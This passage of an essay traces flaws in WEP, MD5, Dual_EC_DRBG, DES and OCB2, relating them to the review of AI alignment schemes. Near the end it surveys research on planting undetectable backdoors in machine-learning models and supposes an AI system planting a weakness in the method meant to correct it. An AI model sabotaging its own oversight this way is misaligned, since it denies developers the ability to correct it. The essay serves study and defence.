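The NSA also had someone on the committee. IEEE 802.11's *Tentative Minutes of full WG meeting* (1995) list Leon Scaldeferri of the NSA as a vice chairman. He is presumably the "Leon S." who explained in January how WEP fitted with an older IEEE security standard. He said a single network-wide key was a bad approach to message security but acceptable for privacy. Fischer's minutes contain no comment from him on repeated keystreams or the checksum.

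In May, Bagby urged the committee to license the real RC4, which he said "has withstood cryptographic test of time" (*Presentation Material for the RC4*, 1995). Outsiders had been able to study it for less than a year and a half.

Two voters came close to identifying one of the flaws. *Section 5 comments from Ballot on Draft Standard D2* (Hayes, 1995) collects objections from a vote that September. One voter wanted to delete the challenge-and-response login, saying it added no security. Another asked for a notice about the challenge text because of what attackers could decrypt, which looks like the leak that Borisov and colleagues described six years later. The login procedure stayed in the standard.

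### Whether that was expert review

When the attacks reached the press in February 2001, the committee's chair, Stuart Kerry, replied in an email reproduced in Slashdot's *Chair of IEEE 802.11 Responds to WEP Security Flaws*. He wrote that WEP came from a completely open process with a large and active membership. That was accurate, but open membership doesn't mean that anyone tried to break the design. The standard also cost hundreds of dollars, and Borisov and colleagues thank two people for helping them obtain a copy.

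Borisov and colleagues claim that public review by experts in cryptographic protocols would "surely" have avoided WEP's problems. They are very likely right about the packet numbers and the checksum, because each of those flaws can be derived in a few lines. Cryptographers had been warning against using CRCs to detect tampering since at least 1985, and specialists found the repeated keystreams several times once they started looking. Simon, Aboba and Moore warned the 802.11 committee of weaknesses in March 2000, Walker did so in October 2000, and the press reported the Berkeley group's results a few months later.

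I would be less sure about RC4, if one goes by what the same reviewers wrote.

In their July 2001 paper, the Berkeley group called a direct attack on the cipher "probably hopeless," but Fluhrer and colleagues published one the same year. There had been earlier hints, as Fluhrer and colleagues cite two messages about weak RC4 keys from September 1995, one by a D. Wagner, presumably the Wagner of the Berkeley group. So a competent review in 1995 would probably have fixed the packet numbers and the checksum, but could easily have left the related keys in place.

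The first warnings about WEP came less than three years after the 1997 standard, and recovery of the key came after about four. That delay mostly reflects how long it took specialists to look at WEP. The weakness in RC4 emerged seven years after the cipher was posted in 1994. Cryptographers were studying RC4 for at least some of that time, so its weakness is a better example of a flaw that survived expert attention.

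WEP as a whole shouldn't count as expert-reviewed before 2000, so it is weak evidence that serious flaws survive years of searching. It does show how easily a committee's approval can be mistaken for expert review. An alignment scheme could likewise go through open meetings, written comments and a vote without anyone competent having tried to break it.

### Use after the break

Kerry's email described the attacks as "not simple to mount" and advised anyone concerned about privacy to keep using WEP. His description was fair for tampering, because the Berkeley group had intercepted traffic with ordinary wireless cards but hadn't built the modified equipment needed to inject packets. WEP was also better than no encryption. But he also called it a very effective deterrent even against sophisticated hackers with substantial money, although the 1994 proposal had promised protection only from casual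 eavesdropping and data injection. That March, Garcia (2001) still judged WEP adequate in *WEP Remains Vulnerable* for small sites and home offices that changed their keys periodically, but the attack on RC4 undercut that advice within the year.

Walker's *A History of 802.11 Security* dates WPA, a stopgap replacement, to 2003 and the ratification of the full replacement, 802.11i, to June 2004. (The full version, sold as WPA2, later proved vulnerable to an attack too.) The new standard did little for people who already owned older equipment. According to Wikipedia's article *Wired Equivalent Privacy*, most of that equipment couldn't be upgraded to stronger encryption, and WEP was often the default option on routers.

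In September 2005, *The Fragmentation Attack in Practice* (Bittau, 2005) reported that WEP was still widely used. By then it had been publicly broken for longer than it had been trusted. Bittau's attack let an intruder send arbitrary data on a network after overhearing a single packet, and he had written a program that automated it. Some equipment could avoid the packet numbers that exposed the key, such as those beginning 3, 255, but *Attacks on the RC4 stream cipher* (Klein, 2008) improved the 2001 attack so that it worked without them.

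## MD5, from the first warnings to a forged certificate

Specialists were attacking the hash function MD5 within two years of its design, whereas they largely ignored WEP until 2000. Ron Rivest designed MD5 in 1991 for RSA Data Security, which kept RC4 a trade secret, and published it in April 1992. *The Status of MD5 After a Recent Attack* (Dobbertin, 1996) described it as the most frequently implemented hash function. MD5 also became the usual choice for signing the certificates that identify websites.

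### Why a collision should take 2⁶⁴ trials

A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. An MD5 hash is 128 bits long, so there are $2^{128}$ possible hashes. The number of possible inputs is unlimited, so collisions must exist.

Suppose Alice has signed a document and Charlie wants a different one with the same hash. Each document he tries has a 1 in $2^{128}$ chance of matching, so he needs about $2^{128}$ trials. If any two matching documents will do, the search is much shorter, for the same reason that WEP's packet numbers repeated so soon. Among $n$ hashes there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, and the chance that none of them match is roughly

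$$e^{-n^2/2^{129}}$$

At $n = 2^{64}$ this is 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of a collision, and about 18% more trials raise that chance to 50%. Cryptographers call this the birthday bound, because by the same arithmetic a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday. A machine that computed a billion hashes a second would need about 585 years to compute $2^{64}$. An attack breaks the collision resistance of MD5 if it finds a collision with much less computation than that.

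### Making differences cancel

MD5 splits a message into 512-bit blocks and keeps a 128-bit state, which starts at a value fixed in the specification. A *compression function* combines the state with each block in turn to give a new state, and the state after the last block is the hash. If two messages reach the same state at the end of a block, adding the same text to both keeps their hashes equal.

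The compression function splits the block into 16 words of 32 bits and the state into four, $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$. It then takes 64 steps of the form

$$A := B + \big((A + \Phi(B,C,D) + X[i] + K) \lll s\big)$$

Here $X[i]$ is a word of the message, $\Phi$ is a function that works bit by bit, $K$ is a constant and $\lll s$ rotates the result left by $s$ places. Each of the four state words serves as $A$ in turn. MD5 runs four rounds of 16 steps and uses each message word once per round.

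In a differential attack, the attacker works through two messages side by side and tracks the difference between the calculations. The steps should spread any difference until it looks random, but the attacker chooses both messages. Suppose that $A$ is larger by 512 in the second calculation and nothing else in the state differs. If the second message's $X[i]$ is smaller by 512, the sums agree and the difference disappears. The hard part is choosing the rest of the message so that the steps before this cancellation change the difference as planned and leave it in a form that a message word can cancel.

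Dobbertin's two blocks, for example, differed only in the word $X[14]$, by 512. MD5 uses that word in steps 15, 26, 36 and 51. The two calculations first differed at step 15, and he arranged for step 26 to make them identical again. The difference came back at step 36 and step 51 removed it, so the last 13 steps gave the same output for both. Both cancellations depended on the same 16 words, so Dobbertin had to solve for them together.

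### Fifteen years of attacks

Den Boer and Bosselaers published the first weakness in MD5 in 1993. They found message blocks for which its compression function gave the same output from two different starting states. Nobody could turn that into a collision in MD5 itself, which always starts from the same state. But Merkle and Damgård had proved that a hash function built like MD5 is secure if its compression function is, and Dobbertin pointed out that their theorem no longer applied to MD5.

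His own result, announced in spring 1996, was much closer to a break. In about ten hours on a PC, he could find two different blocks that gave the same output from the same starting state. But that starting state came out of his calculation and wasn't the one in the specification. He wrote that extending the attack to the specified state would take hard further work, that he expected somebody to manage it, and that new signature systems should not use MD5.

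RSA Data Security's own research arm agreed that November. In *On Recent Results for MD2, MD4 and MD5*, Robshaw (1996) told developers to expect full collisions and to keep MD5 out of new applications that depended on there being none. He thought vendors could probably replace it safely in existing products during their normal release cycle, partly because signatures already made were safe. Forging one means matching a fixed document, and Dobbertin's method doesn't help with that. He was right, but this gives little protection to a certificate authority, a company that signs new documents sent to it by strangers.

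The full break came in August 2004, when Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues presented actual MD5 collisions. Each message in a colliding pair had two specially constructed blocks. The first blocks left a small, planned difference between the two messages' internal states, and the second blocks cancelled it. The method worked from any starting state, including the one in the specification, and took between 15 minutes and an hour. *Updated Security Considerations for the MD5 Message-Digest and the HMAC-MD5 Algorithms* (Turner and Chen, 2011) lists later versions that took about a minute on a notebook computer by 2006 and ten seconds or less by 2007.

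Wang's pairs still had to be identical before and after the special blocks, and the blocks looked like random data. In 2005 Lenstra, de Weger and Wang hid such blocks inside public keys, which look random anyway, and produced two certificates with different keys and the same valid signature. Both certificates named the same owner, so they were of little use to an impostor.

Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger removed that limit in 2007 with the *chosen-prefix collision*, which lets the attacker begin the two messages however he likes. He runs a birthday search, trying extra bits after each beginning until the difference between the two internal states has a form he can cancel, and then adds blocks that each remove part of it. Colliding certificates could now name different people. But a certificate begins with a serial number and dates that the authority fills in, and the attacker had to know them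 before he started calculating.

### The rogue certificate authority

In July 2008 a team that included Stevens began looking for a real authority that would sign one of these certificates. According to *MD5 considered harmful today* (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, 2008), the team collected more than 100,000 certificates from the web, about 30,000 of them from authorities that the Firefox browser trusted. About 9,000 of those 30,000 had MD5 signatures. Six authorities had signed with MD5 that year, four years after Wang's collisions. One of the six, RapidSSL, accounted for 97% of the MD5 certificates, and another carried the name of RSA Data Security.

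RapidSSL's system was automatic and therefore predictable. It issued each certificate exactly six seconds after the customer's last click and numbered certificates in sequence, using 800 to 1,000 numbers between Thursday night and Sunday night. The team bought a certificate on a Thursday to learn the current number, then computed a collision for a certificate numbered about 1,000 higher. On Sunday evening they bought more certificates to push the counter to just below their target, then made the last click at the planned second. On the first three weekends the attempt failed because a click came a second late or another customer took the number. The fourth attempt worked, and by then the team had spent $657 on certificates.

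The collision took about 18 hours on more than 200 PlayStation 3 consoles and then three to ten hours on a desktop PC. The whole computation required a little over $2^{51}$ uses of the compression function, several thousand times fewer than the birthday bound.

RapidSSL had signed an ordinary certificate for the team's own website, with the colliding blocks hidden in its public key. The forged twin listed its owner as a certificate authority and had the blocks in a comment field. Everything after the blocks had to be the same in both, so the ordinary certificate's statement that its owner was *not* an authority ended up in the twin's comment field, where browsers ignored it. The team copied the signature to the twin and could then use it to issue certificates for any website, such as a bank's. All common browsers would have accepted these, but as a precaution the team had dated the twin to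 August 2004, the month of Wang's announcement, so that browsers would reject it as expired.

The attack did not let anyone copy the signature from an honest customer's certificate onto a forged one. It also depended on RapidSSL's predictable serial numbers, and many authorities already used random ones, which would have stopped it. Finding an input that produces a given hash remained infeasible. Turner and Chen report that the best known method takes $2^{123.4}$ operations.

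### How late the withdrawal was

VeriSign, which owned RapidSSL, stopped using MD5 for RapidSSL certificates as soon as the team published on 30 December 2008, and promised to stop using it for all website certificates within a month. The US government's computer emergency team told everyone to stop using MD5 in any capacity. In 2009, Microsoft changed its rules for the authorities that Windows trusts. In 2011, the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body of certificate authorities and browser makers, adopted requirements that excluded MD5. That same year, the Internet Engineering Task Force published a document in which Turner and Chen declared MD5 unacceptable for signatures and replaced the security section of the 1992 specification. Most authorities had stopped using MD5 by then, many of them before 2008, so the formal bans mainly confirmed existing practice.

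This looks like a case in which experts saw the weakness early and users acted late. Whether the numbers agree depends on which result counts as the discovery:

| Result taken as the discovery | Years since the 1991 design | Years until RapidSSL stopped (end of 2008) | Years until the industry ban (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same output from two starting states, 1993 | 2 | 15 | 18 |
| Two colliding blocks from the wrong starting state, 1996 | 5 | 12 | 15 |
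| Full collisions, 2004 | 13 | 4 | 7 |

Strictly, the time to discovery is 13 years, because nobody had published a way to make MD5 itself collide before 2004. By that measure, discovery took longer than withdrawal. But those 13 years are unlike the 17 that passed before Lowe's attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol, which nobody had predicted. Anyone who read the specialist literature in 1996 knew that experts expected MD5 to fail and which hash functions they recommended instead. Five years is a better measure of how long the flawed design looked sound to the people best able to judge it, and most of the remaining time was delay by users.

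Some of the delay is understandable. Every attack before 2008 had a restriction that made it hard to use against a real authority, while the cost of replacing MD5 was certain. AI developers also keep using training methods they know have defects. Turner and Chen's history of collision attacks lists nothing between 1996 and 2004, so a company that ignored Dobbertin would have seemed right for eight years. Their history doesn't show whether experts spent those years failing to break MD5 or working on something else.

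Some continued use was also harmless. A system that uses MD5 to detect accidental errors in a file doesn't depend on collisions being hard to find, and Turner and Chen saw no urgent need to remove MD5 from HMAC, a method of authenticating messages with a shared key. So a system's use of MD5 in 2020 doesn't by itself show that anyone was at risk.

Experts could give early warning because they can attack parts of a hash function separately. Attacks on two of the three rounds of MD4, the predecessor of MD5, came about four years before Dobbertin found full collisions in 1995. He also broke two of the three rounds of a related design, RIPEMD, and Wang's group published full collisions for it in 2004. But experts can't tell from a partial break when a full one will come. Robshaw reported that only a final checksum had stopped an attack on Rivest's older MD2. He told developers to expect full collisions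 there too, but gave no date. The Needham–Schroeder protocol had no rounds to remove, and its flaw was a single omission, Bob's name in the second message, so there was no easier version for someone to break first.

### Flame

Even after certificate authorities stopped signing with MD5, some of the danger remained because software still accepted old MD5 signatures. In May 2012 investigators found Flame, an espionage program that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. Flame could pose as Microsoft's update server on a local network and send other machines a fake Windows update with a valid signature. The signature was valid because Flame's makers had used an MD5 collision to forge a certificate. They got one of Microsoft's systems to sign a harmless-looking certificate, then copied its signature to another certificate that had the same MD5 hash but could be used to sign software.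 Fillinger and Stevens (2015), in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, explain that Microsoft had been moving its new signatures away from MD5 since at least 2008 but had overlooked a service that issued licences for Terminal Server.

Of the two colliding messages, only the forged certificate survived. Stevens had a technique for recovering the colliding part of a missing message by guessing how the two messages differed and checking whether the difference cancelled. It worked on Flame, and the pattern of cancelling differences matched no published chosen-prefix attack. That June, CWI, the Amsterdam research institute where he worked, quoted him as saying that the new variant had required "world-class cryptanalysis".

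Fillinger and Stevens were less impressed when they reconstructed the attack in 2015. They estimated that its most likely version required $2^{49.3}$ uses of the compression function, or about 40,000 hours on one processor core. That is nearly 27 times as many uses as the $2^{44.55}$ required by the method that Stevens and his colleagues published in 2009. Flame's makers clearly had expertise, but Fillinger and Stevens found no sign of techniques better than the public ones, and several parts of the attack were inefficient.

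So somebody, almost certainly a government, had privately found a way to exploit MD5. The *Washington Post*, citing unnamed officials, reported that Flame was a joint American and Israeli project. The exploit doesn't show that its makers knew MD5 was weak before the public did. It used variants of the differences that Wang's group had published, so it probably dates from after 2004, when the weakness was public. We don't know whether it predates the chosen-prefix collisions of 2007. One laboratory traced Flame's activity back to at least 2010, and another found a file from 2007 that may belong to an early version, but neither finding dates the collision method. Free tools that could have done the same job were available from mid-2009. Fillinger and Stevens suggest that Flame's makers either preferred to build their own or already had one.

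The inefficiency is hard to interpret. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer quoted by Network Computing at the time, would have expected intelligence agencies to be very reluctant to put a new technique into malware that somebody might find. On that view, Flame's makers may have used a method they were willing to expose, so it is little evidence of how good their best method was. Fillinger and Stevens doubt that the makers were holding back, because no outsider was then known to be able to reconstruct an attack from a single certificate, and anyone worried about exposure could have used the free tools.

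## Dual_EC_DRBG and weaknesses that one party knows about

Flame's makers exploited a weakness that was already public. A designer can also build in a weakness and keep the means of exploiting it secret. Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) is a random number generator that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2006. Anyone who knows one secret number can predict its output, and the NSA, which supplied the design, very probably knew that number.

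Cryptographic software needs random numbers. Some, such as keys, must stay secret, while others, such as nonces, are often sent over the network where anyone can read them. As Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen explain in *Dual EC* (2015), a computer collects a little physical randomness and stretches it with an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator. The generator keeps an internal number, its *state*. At each step it computes some output from the state and replaces the state with a new one. These steps add no randomness, so anyone who learns the state can compute all the later output, including the next secret key. The output that an eavesdropper sees must therefore reveal nothing about the state.

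### Two points on a curve

Dual EC uses points on an elliptic curve, which here are pairs of whole numbers $(x,y)$ that satisfy an equation of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$ modulo a large prime. A rule for adding two points gives a third, so one can add $s$ copies of a point $P$ to get another point, $sP$. Computing $sP$ is quick even when $s$ is 256 bits long, but nobody knows a fast way to recover $s$ from $P$ and $sP$ on an ordinary computer.

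The standard fixes two points, $P$ and $Q$. If $x(\cdot)$ is the first coordinate of a point and $s_i$ is the state, each step computes

$$r_i = x(s_i Q), \qquad s_{i+1} = x(s_i P)$$

The generator throws away the first 16 of the 256 bits of $r_i$, outputs the other 240 bits (30 bytes), and moves on to the state $s_{i+1}$.

Now suppose that an attacker knows a number $e$ for which $P = eQ$, and that he sees all of $r_i$. He puts $r_i$ into the curve's equation and finds the point $R = s_iQ$. (There are two points with that first coordinate, but either will do.) Then he multiplies it by $e$:

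$$eR = e\,s_i Q = s_i(eQ) = s_i P$$

The first coordinate of the result is the next state, though he never learned $s_i$.

This is easy to check on the small curve $y^2 = x^3 + 2x + 2$ modulo 17, with $Q = (5,1)$ and $P = 3Q = (10,6)$. If the state is 2, the generator computes $2Q = (6,3)$ and outputs 6. An eavesdropper who knows that $P = 3Q$ triples $(6,3)$ and gets $(16,13)$. The x-coordinate, 16, is the generator's next state, from which he can compute the next output, 10.

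In the real generator, the attacker lacks 16 bits of $r_i$, so he tries all $2^{16}$ (65,536) possibilities. About half of them correspond to points on the curve, leaving about 32,000 candidate states. He runs each one forward and compares the result with the next bytes of output. Shumow and Ferguson describe trying this with a $Q$ of their own in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, the slides of a 2007 talk. Two more bytes were enough to identify the state in every experiment. By chance, a wrong candidate should also match those bytes in about two runs out of five, and the attacker then needs slightly more output.

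The number of points on the curve is prime, so for every possible $Q$ some $e$ satisfies $P = eQ$. Calculating $e$ from $P$ and $Q$ is infeasible. But a designer who picks a secret number $d$ and sets $Q = dP$ can easily calculate $e$, which is the inverse of $d$ modulo the number of points. The designer could instead derive $Q$ by hashing a public string, so that nobody would know $e$.

### What the reviewers knew

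Dual EC appeared in June 2004 in a draft American National Standards Institute (ANSI) standard that NIST posted for a workshop. That October John Kelsey, a co-author of the NIST version, asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at the workshop, where $Q$ came from. According to emails that Bernstein and colleagues reproduce, Johnson replied that $Q$ was essentially the public key for some random private key. He added that there was another way to generate $Q$, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and he was "not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he hadn't seen at the time why this mattered.

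By January 2005 Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the company Certicom had applied for a patent on ways to use the back door and ways to avoid it. Kelsey recalls that Ferguson reported the attack to the ANSI committee the same year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that other users could reasonably generate their own. NIST added an appendix on how to generate new points, but recommended against doing so and refused certification to anyone who did.

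Two papers in the spring of 2006 also showed that Dual EC's output was measurably biased. The obvious fix was to output far fewer bits per step, which would have closed the back door too, because the attacker would have had too many missing bits to guess. NIST published the standard in June 2006 with the bias still in it.

In an internal draft, Kelsey asked for help from "one of the NSA guys" with the section on this type of generator, because it was at the limit of his competence. So the standards body relied on the NSA, which had designed the generator, to help check it.

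The first full public description was probably Certicom's patent application, published in July 2006, which hardly anyone noticed. Shumow and Ferguson got more attention at the Crypto conference in August 2007. They said they weren't accusing NIST of planting a back door and didn't know how $Q$ had been chosen. Bruce Schneier told the public about it that November in his essay *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* NIST kept Dual EC and wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers.

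The flaw was therefore discovered about two years after the 2004 draft if the patent counts as the discovery, or three if the talk does. Reviewers of the Needham–Schroeder protocol had missed its flaw for much longer. Several experts found the Dual_EC_DRBG flaw before the standard was final, but the standard went ahead anyway.

### Exposure and withdrawal

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, including memos that appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST's lists showed Dual EC in dozens of commercial libraries, although cryptographers had assumed that nobody used it. It was the default in BSAFE, a library that RSA Security sold to software developers. Within two weeks RSA advised its customers not to use Dual EC, according to an update to Matthew Green's *The Many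 Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default.

NIST dropped the generator in April 2014, nearly seven years after the talk. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014), posted the same month, reported the first measurements of how the back door would work in practice. The team attacked four libraries that implement TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. They didn't have the secret number for the official points, so they replaced the points with ones whose secret number they knew.

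TLS sends only 28 consecutive random bytes in the clear, two short of a full block, so the attacker usually has to guess 32 bits instead of 16. On a cluster of 16 processors, one version of BSAFE took at most about two seconds to break because it also revealed other output. The Java version took about an hour, and Microsoft's library took between one and three hours. A bug in OpenSSL stopped Dual EC from running at all, although the library had passed certification.

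A revision of the standard in March 2007 made some software easier to attack. In the 2006 version, software could mix extra input, such as the time, into the state before multiplying by $P$, which broke the link between one block of output and the next state. The revision added an update before the mixing, which restored the link. Of the four libraries, only OpenSSL mixed in extra input, so the back door worked in the other three under either version. The revision was officially meant to protect past output if someone stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have done this without helping an attacker.

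In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewall software. The software used Dual EC with Juniper's own choice of the constant $Q$, which somebody had replaced in 2012. Whoever made the change could presumably decrypt traffic that companies sent through the firewalls. Juniper had meant to pass Dual EC's output through a second generator, which would have hidden it, but a programming error skipped that step. So one party can design a back door and another can take it over just by changing a constant.

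### Whether the NSA held the key

The value $e$ provably exists, and the TLS experiments show what someone who knew it could do. The claim that the NSA knew $e$ is an inference. Nobody has published $e$, and examining the points can't settle whether the NSA knew it, because $e$ would exist even if $Q$ had been chosen honestly.

The inference is still strong, because the NSA supplied the points, could have generated them with a known $e$, and reportedly paid for the generator's use. Richard George, a former technical director at the agency, offered an innocent explanation in 2014, saying that the NSA had wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use and expected nobody else to use something so slow and ugly. That could explain why the agency wanted to keep a particular $Q$, but not why Johnson couldn't discuss a safer way of choosing one, or why the NSA would pay a company to use a generator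 it expected everyone to avoid.

The NSA's intent is harder to judge in a related case. In 2008 an NSA employee co-wrote a proposal to let computers using TLS send longer random strings unencrypted, which would have shortened the attack from about $2^{31}$ steps to $2^{15}$. Project Bullrun's *Extended Random* (2014) found no security benefit in the proposal and gives two possible explanations. Either the NSA wrongly believed that the change made TLS safer, or it wanted to make the attack easier. The proposal's text is compatible with both.

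### DES, where the secret helped users

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) looked at least as suspicious in its day. IBM designed it with advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it in 1977. The cipher scrambles data with eight fixed tables called S-boxes. IBM didn't fully explain how it had chosen them, and critics suspected a hidden weakness.

Around 1990 two academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published *differential cryptanalysis*. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and uses the differences in the outputs to work out the key. The attacks on MD5 apply the same idea to a hash function. The method defeated several other ciphers but was of little practical use against DES, although slightly different S-boxes would have made DES much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, explained that IBM had known about the method by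 1974, had chosen the S-boxes to resist it, and had kept quiet after talks with the NSA, which also knew the method.

For about 16 years, two organisations understood an attack that no academic had published, and they used that knowledge to strengthen DES. But the NSA also wanted DES to have a shorter key, which would make it easier to break. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit DES key in less than three days by trying possible keys.

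DES and Dual EC looked similar to outsiders because both contained constants that nobody had properly explained, and the NSA had a part in both. A reviewer who took this as proof of sabotage in 1980 would have been wrong about the DES S-boxes, but dismissing it in 2006 would have meant missing the problem with $Q$ in Dual EC.

A saboteur could also use private knowledge like IBM's. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014) consider an attacker who knows of a weakness in some elliptic curves that the public doesn't know about. He can search for a weak curve that meets the public's criteria, and how much searching he must do depends on how strict those criteria are. Unlike Dual EC, the resulting standard might contain no trapdoor that a reviewer could see.

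Nobody knows about an accidental flaw at first, so reviewers may find it before attackers do. Someone who plants a flaw can exploit it from the first day, and can also hide it where reviewers are unlikely to look, argue against repairs, and encourage people to adopt the design. The best-hidden planted flaws may never become public, so the public record probably undercounts planted flaws by more than it undercounts mistakes.

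### Back doors in trained models

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) present the closest result in machine learning in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that pays a company to train a *classifier*, a model that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The company wants to sell applicants small changes to their forms that guarantee approval, such as changing the requested amount by a few pounds. The bank must not be able to tell the model from one trained honestly.

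Their first construction works on any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures are possible. The company adds a check to the model that treats part of each application as a message and part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find even one application on which the altered model and the original differ, so testing won't reveal the change. However, someone who reads the model's code may notice the signature check.

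The second construction survives even a full inspection of the model, though only for simple networks with one hidden layer. In one version, each unit in that layer multiplies the input by a list of random weights, adds a random offset, and takes a cosine. The company draws the weights from a distribution that looks normal but has a faint striped pattern in one secret direction. A certain secret vector $k$ then shifts every cosine by about half a turn:

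$$\cos(\theta + \pi) = -\cos\theta$$

Adding $k$ to any input therefore reverses the sign of every unit, and with it the decision. Detecting the stripes is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The company only has to tamper with the random numbers, so it can follow the prescribed training method on the bank's own data. As with $Q$, the trapdoor is in numbers that are supposed to have no hidden structure.

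The theorem assumes that the lattice problems are hard and that the inspector sees only the finished model and its training data. It also assumes that the first layer stays fixed during training. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* points out that training a modern network changes every layer, which might erase the pattern. Anyone who sees an application before and after it is altered can subtract one from the other to get $k$.

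A further weakness is that the key may give its holder little advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in the lattice version, an outsider can efficiently find misleading inputs at least as strong as those the key provides. This doesn't contradict the original proof, which was sound but showed only that nobody could detect the tampering.

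### Later attacks and defences

Each attempt to plant undetectable back doors in larger networks has required a new assumption. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers many more kinds of model, but only if honest developers also scramble their models with a cryptographic technique that is still far from practical. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted back doors in ordinary image classifiers, with success rates above 93% on one standard set of pictures. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing. Their proof compares the altered model with a copy of the original with random noise added. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) objects that the noisy copy isn't the original model, so the proof doesn't rule out a detector that rejects noisy weights.

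Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction works for deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training, with some restrictions on the other layers. The key is a vector that the trainer can add to any input, such as a picture, to make it very different while leaving the output almost unchanged. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely tell the altered models from honest ones, because honest models also have pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output. The trainer's only advantage is knowing where to find these pairs, and whoever knew $e$ had the same kind of advantage.

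In many backdoor attacks, the attacker corrupts only the labels of some training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that a trigger planted this way can't be cryptographically hidden from someone with full access to the model, because a training run that teaches the model to recognise the trigger would teach a defender's copy too. The defender needs as many correctly labelled examples as the attacker used, including some that set off the trigger, and obtaining those may be the hard part. The result doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights or chooses the random numbers.

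A user can sometimes remove a back door without finding it. Suppose a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers on a few inputs that its author chose. A user who wants $x + y$ can pick a random $u$ and have the program compute $(x+u) + (y-u)$ in pieces, so that the program never receives the pair that triggers a wrong answer. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to machine learning models, but its method requires the correct answers to follow a fairly simple pattern, such as a nearly linear one. The answers to most questions that people put to a language model probably don't follow such a pattern.

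### If an AI system helps to write the scheme

To argue from accidental flaws, we have to assume that the designers would have fixed them had they known. That may not hold if AI systems help to write alignment schemes. A system whose aims differed from its developers' would have a motive to leave a weakness in the method meant to correct it. Whether any system has such aims is a separate question, and these theorems don't show that one could succeed, because they are about people who plant back doors in models. But a flaw in a training method or a test might not need cryptography, since a gap in a set of test questions is useful to anyone who knows where it is.

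Someone who planted a flaw deliberately could choose one meant to outlast the review they expected. The time it took to discover honest mistakes would then be a poor guide to how long a planted flaw would last. Audits of models with deliberately planted objectives would be a closer comparison.

Dual EC's history suggests some precautions for developers. Asking an AI system to check or explain its own scheme would repeat Kelsey's mistake with the NSA. Developers could also make arbitrary choices themselves, such as the random seeds and test cases, instead of leaving them to the system. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues likewise suggest that the client supply the random numbers when training is outsourced. If a system could influence training only through labels, Kaneko's result would limit how well it could hide a trigger, but the limit would apply only against someone who had enough examples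 of the trigger.

Developers also would not have to prove bad intent before acting. NIST kept Dual EC in 2007 because it had no evidence that anyone held the secret, but even without that evidence, it could have replaced $Q$ with a point derived from a public string.

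## OCB2 and WPA2, which broke despite security proofs

Since the late 1990s, the leading cryptography conferences have tended to reject new designs without a security proof. OCB2, an encryption method from 2004, had such a proof. So did the main parts of WPA2, the system that replaced WEP on Wi-Fi networks. Researchers broke both after about 14 years. The proof for OCB2 contained an error, while the proofs for WPA2 were correct but didn't cover the flaw.

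### What OCB2 promised

OCB2 is an *authenticated encryption* scheme. With such a scheme, an eavesdropper should learn nothing about a message except its length, and the receiver should reject anything that didn't come from someone with the key. WEP met neither requirement. To make forgeries detectable, the sender computes a short string called a *tag* from the message and the key. The receiver computes it again and discards the message if the two tags differ.

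Phillip Rogaway designed OCB2 to be fast. It relies on a block cipher such as AES, which scrambles 128 bits at a time under a secret key, and it uses the cipher about once for each block of the message. Write $E(X)$ for the result of scrambling $X$. The sender picks a nonce $N$, computes the secret number $L = E(N)$, and doubles it for each block to get a series of masks: $2L$, $4L$, $8L$ and so on. The arithmetic has XOR in place of addition, so $6L = 4L \oplus 2L$. A message of two full blocks, $M_1$ and $M_2$, becomes

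$$
\begin{aligned}
C_1 &= 2L \oplus E(2L \oplus M_1)\\
C_2 &= M_2 \oplus E(4L \oplus \ell)\\
T &= E(12L \oplus M_1 \oplus M_2)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $T$ is the tag and $\ell$ is the length of the last block, in this case 128, written out as a block. OCB2 treats the last block differently because it may be shorter than the others. In a one-block message, the only block is also the last:

$$C_1 = M_1 \oplus E(2L \oplus \ell), \qquad T = E(6L \oplus M_1)$$

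### The rule that the proof needed

Minematsu (2018), in *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*, sets out how Rogaway's proof worked. OCB2 uses the block cipher in two ways, each with a mask $\Delta$:

$$\text{XEX:}\;\; \Delta \oplus E(\Delta \oplus X) \qquad\qquad \text{XE:}\;\; E(\Delta \oplus X)$$

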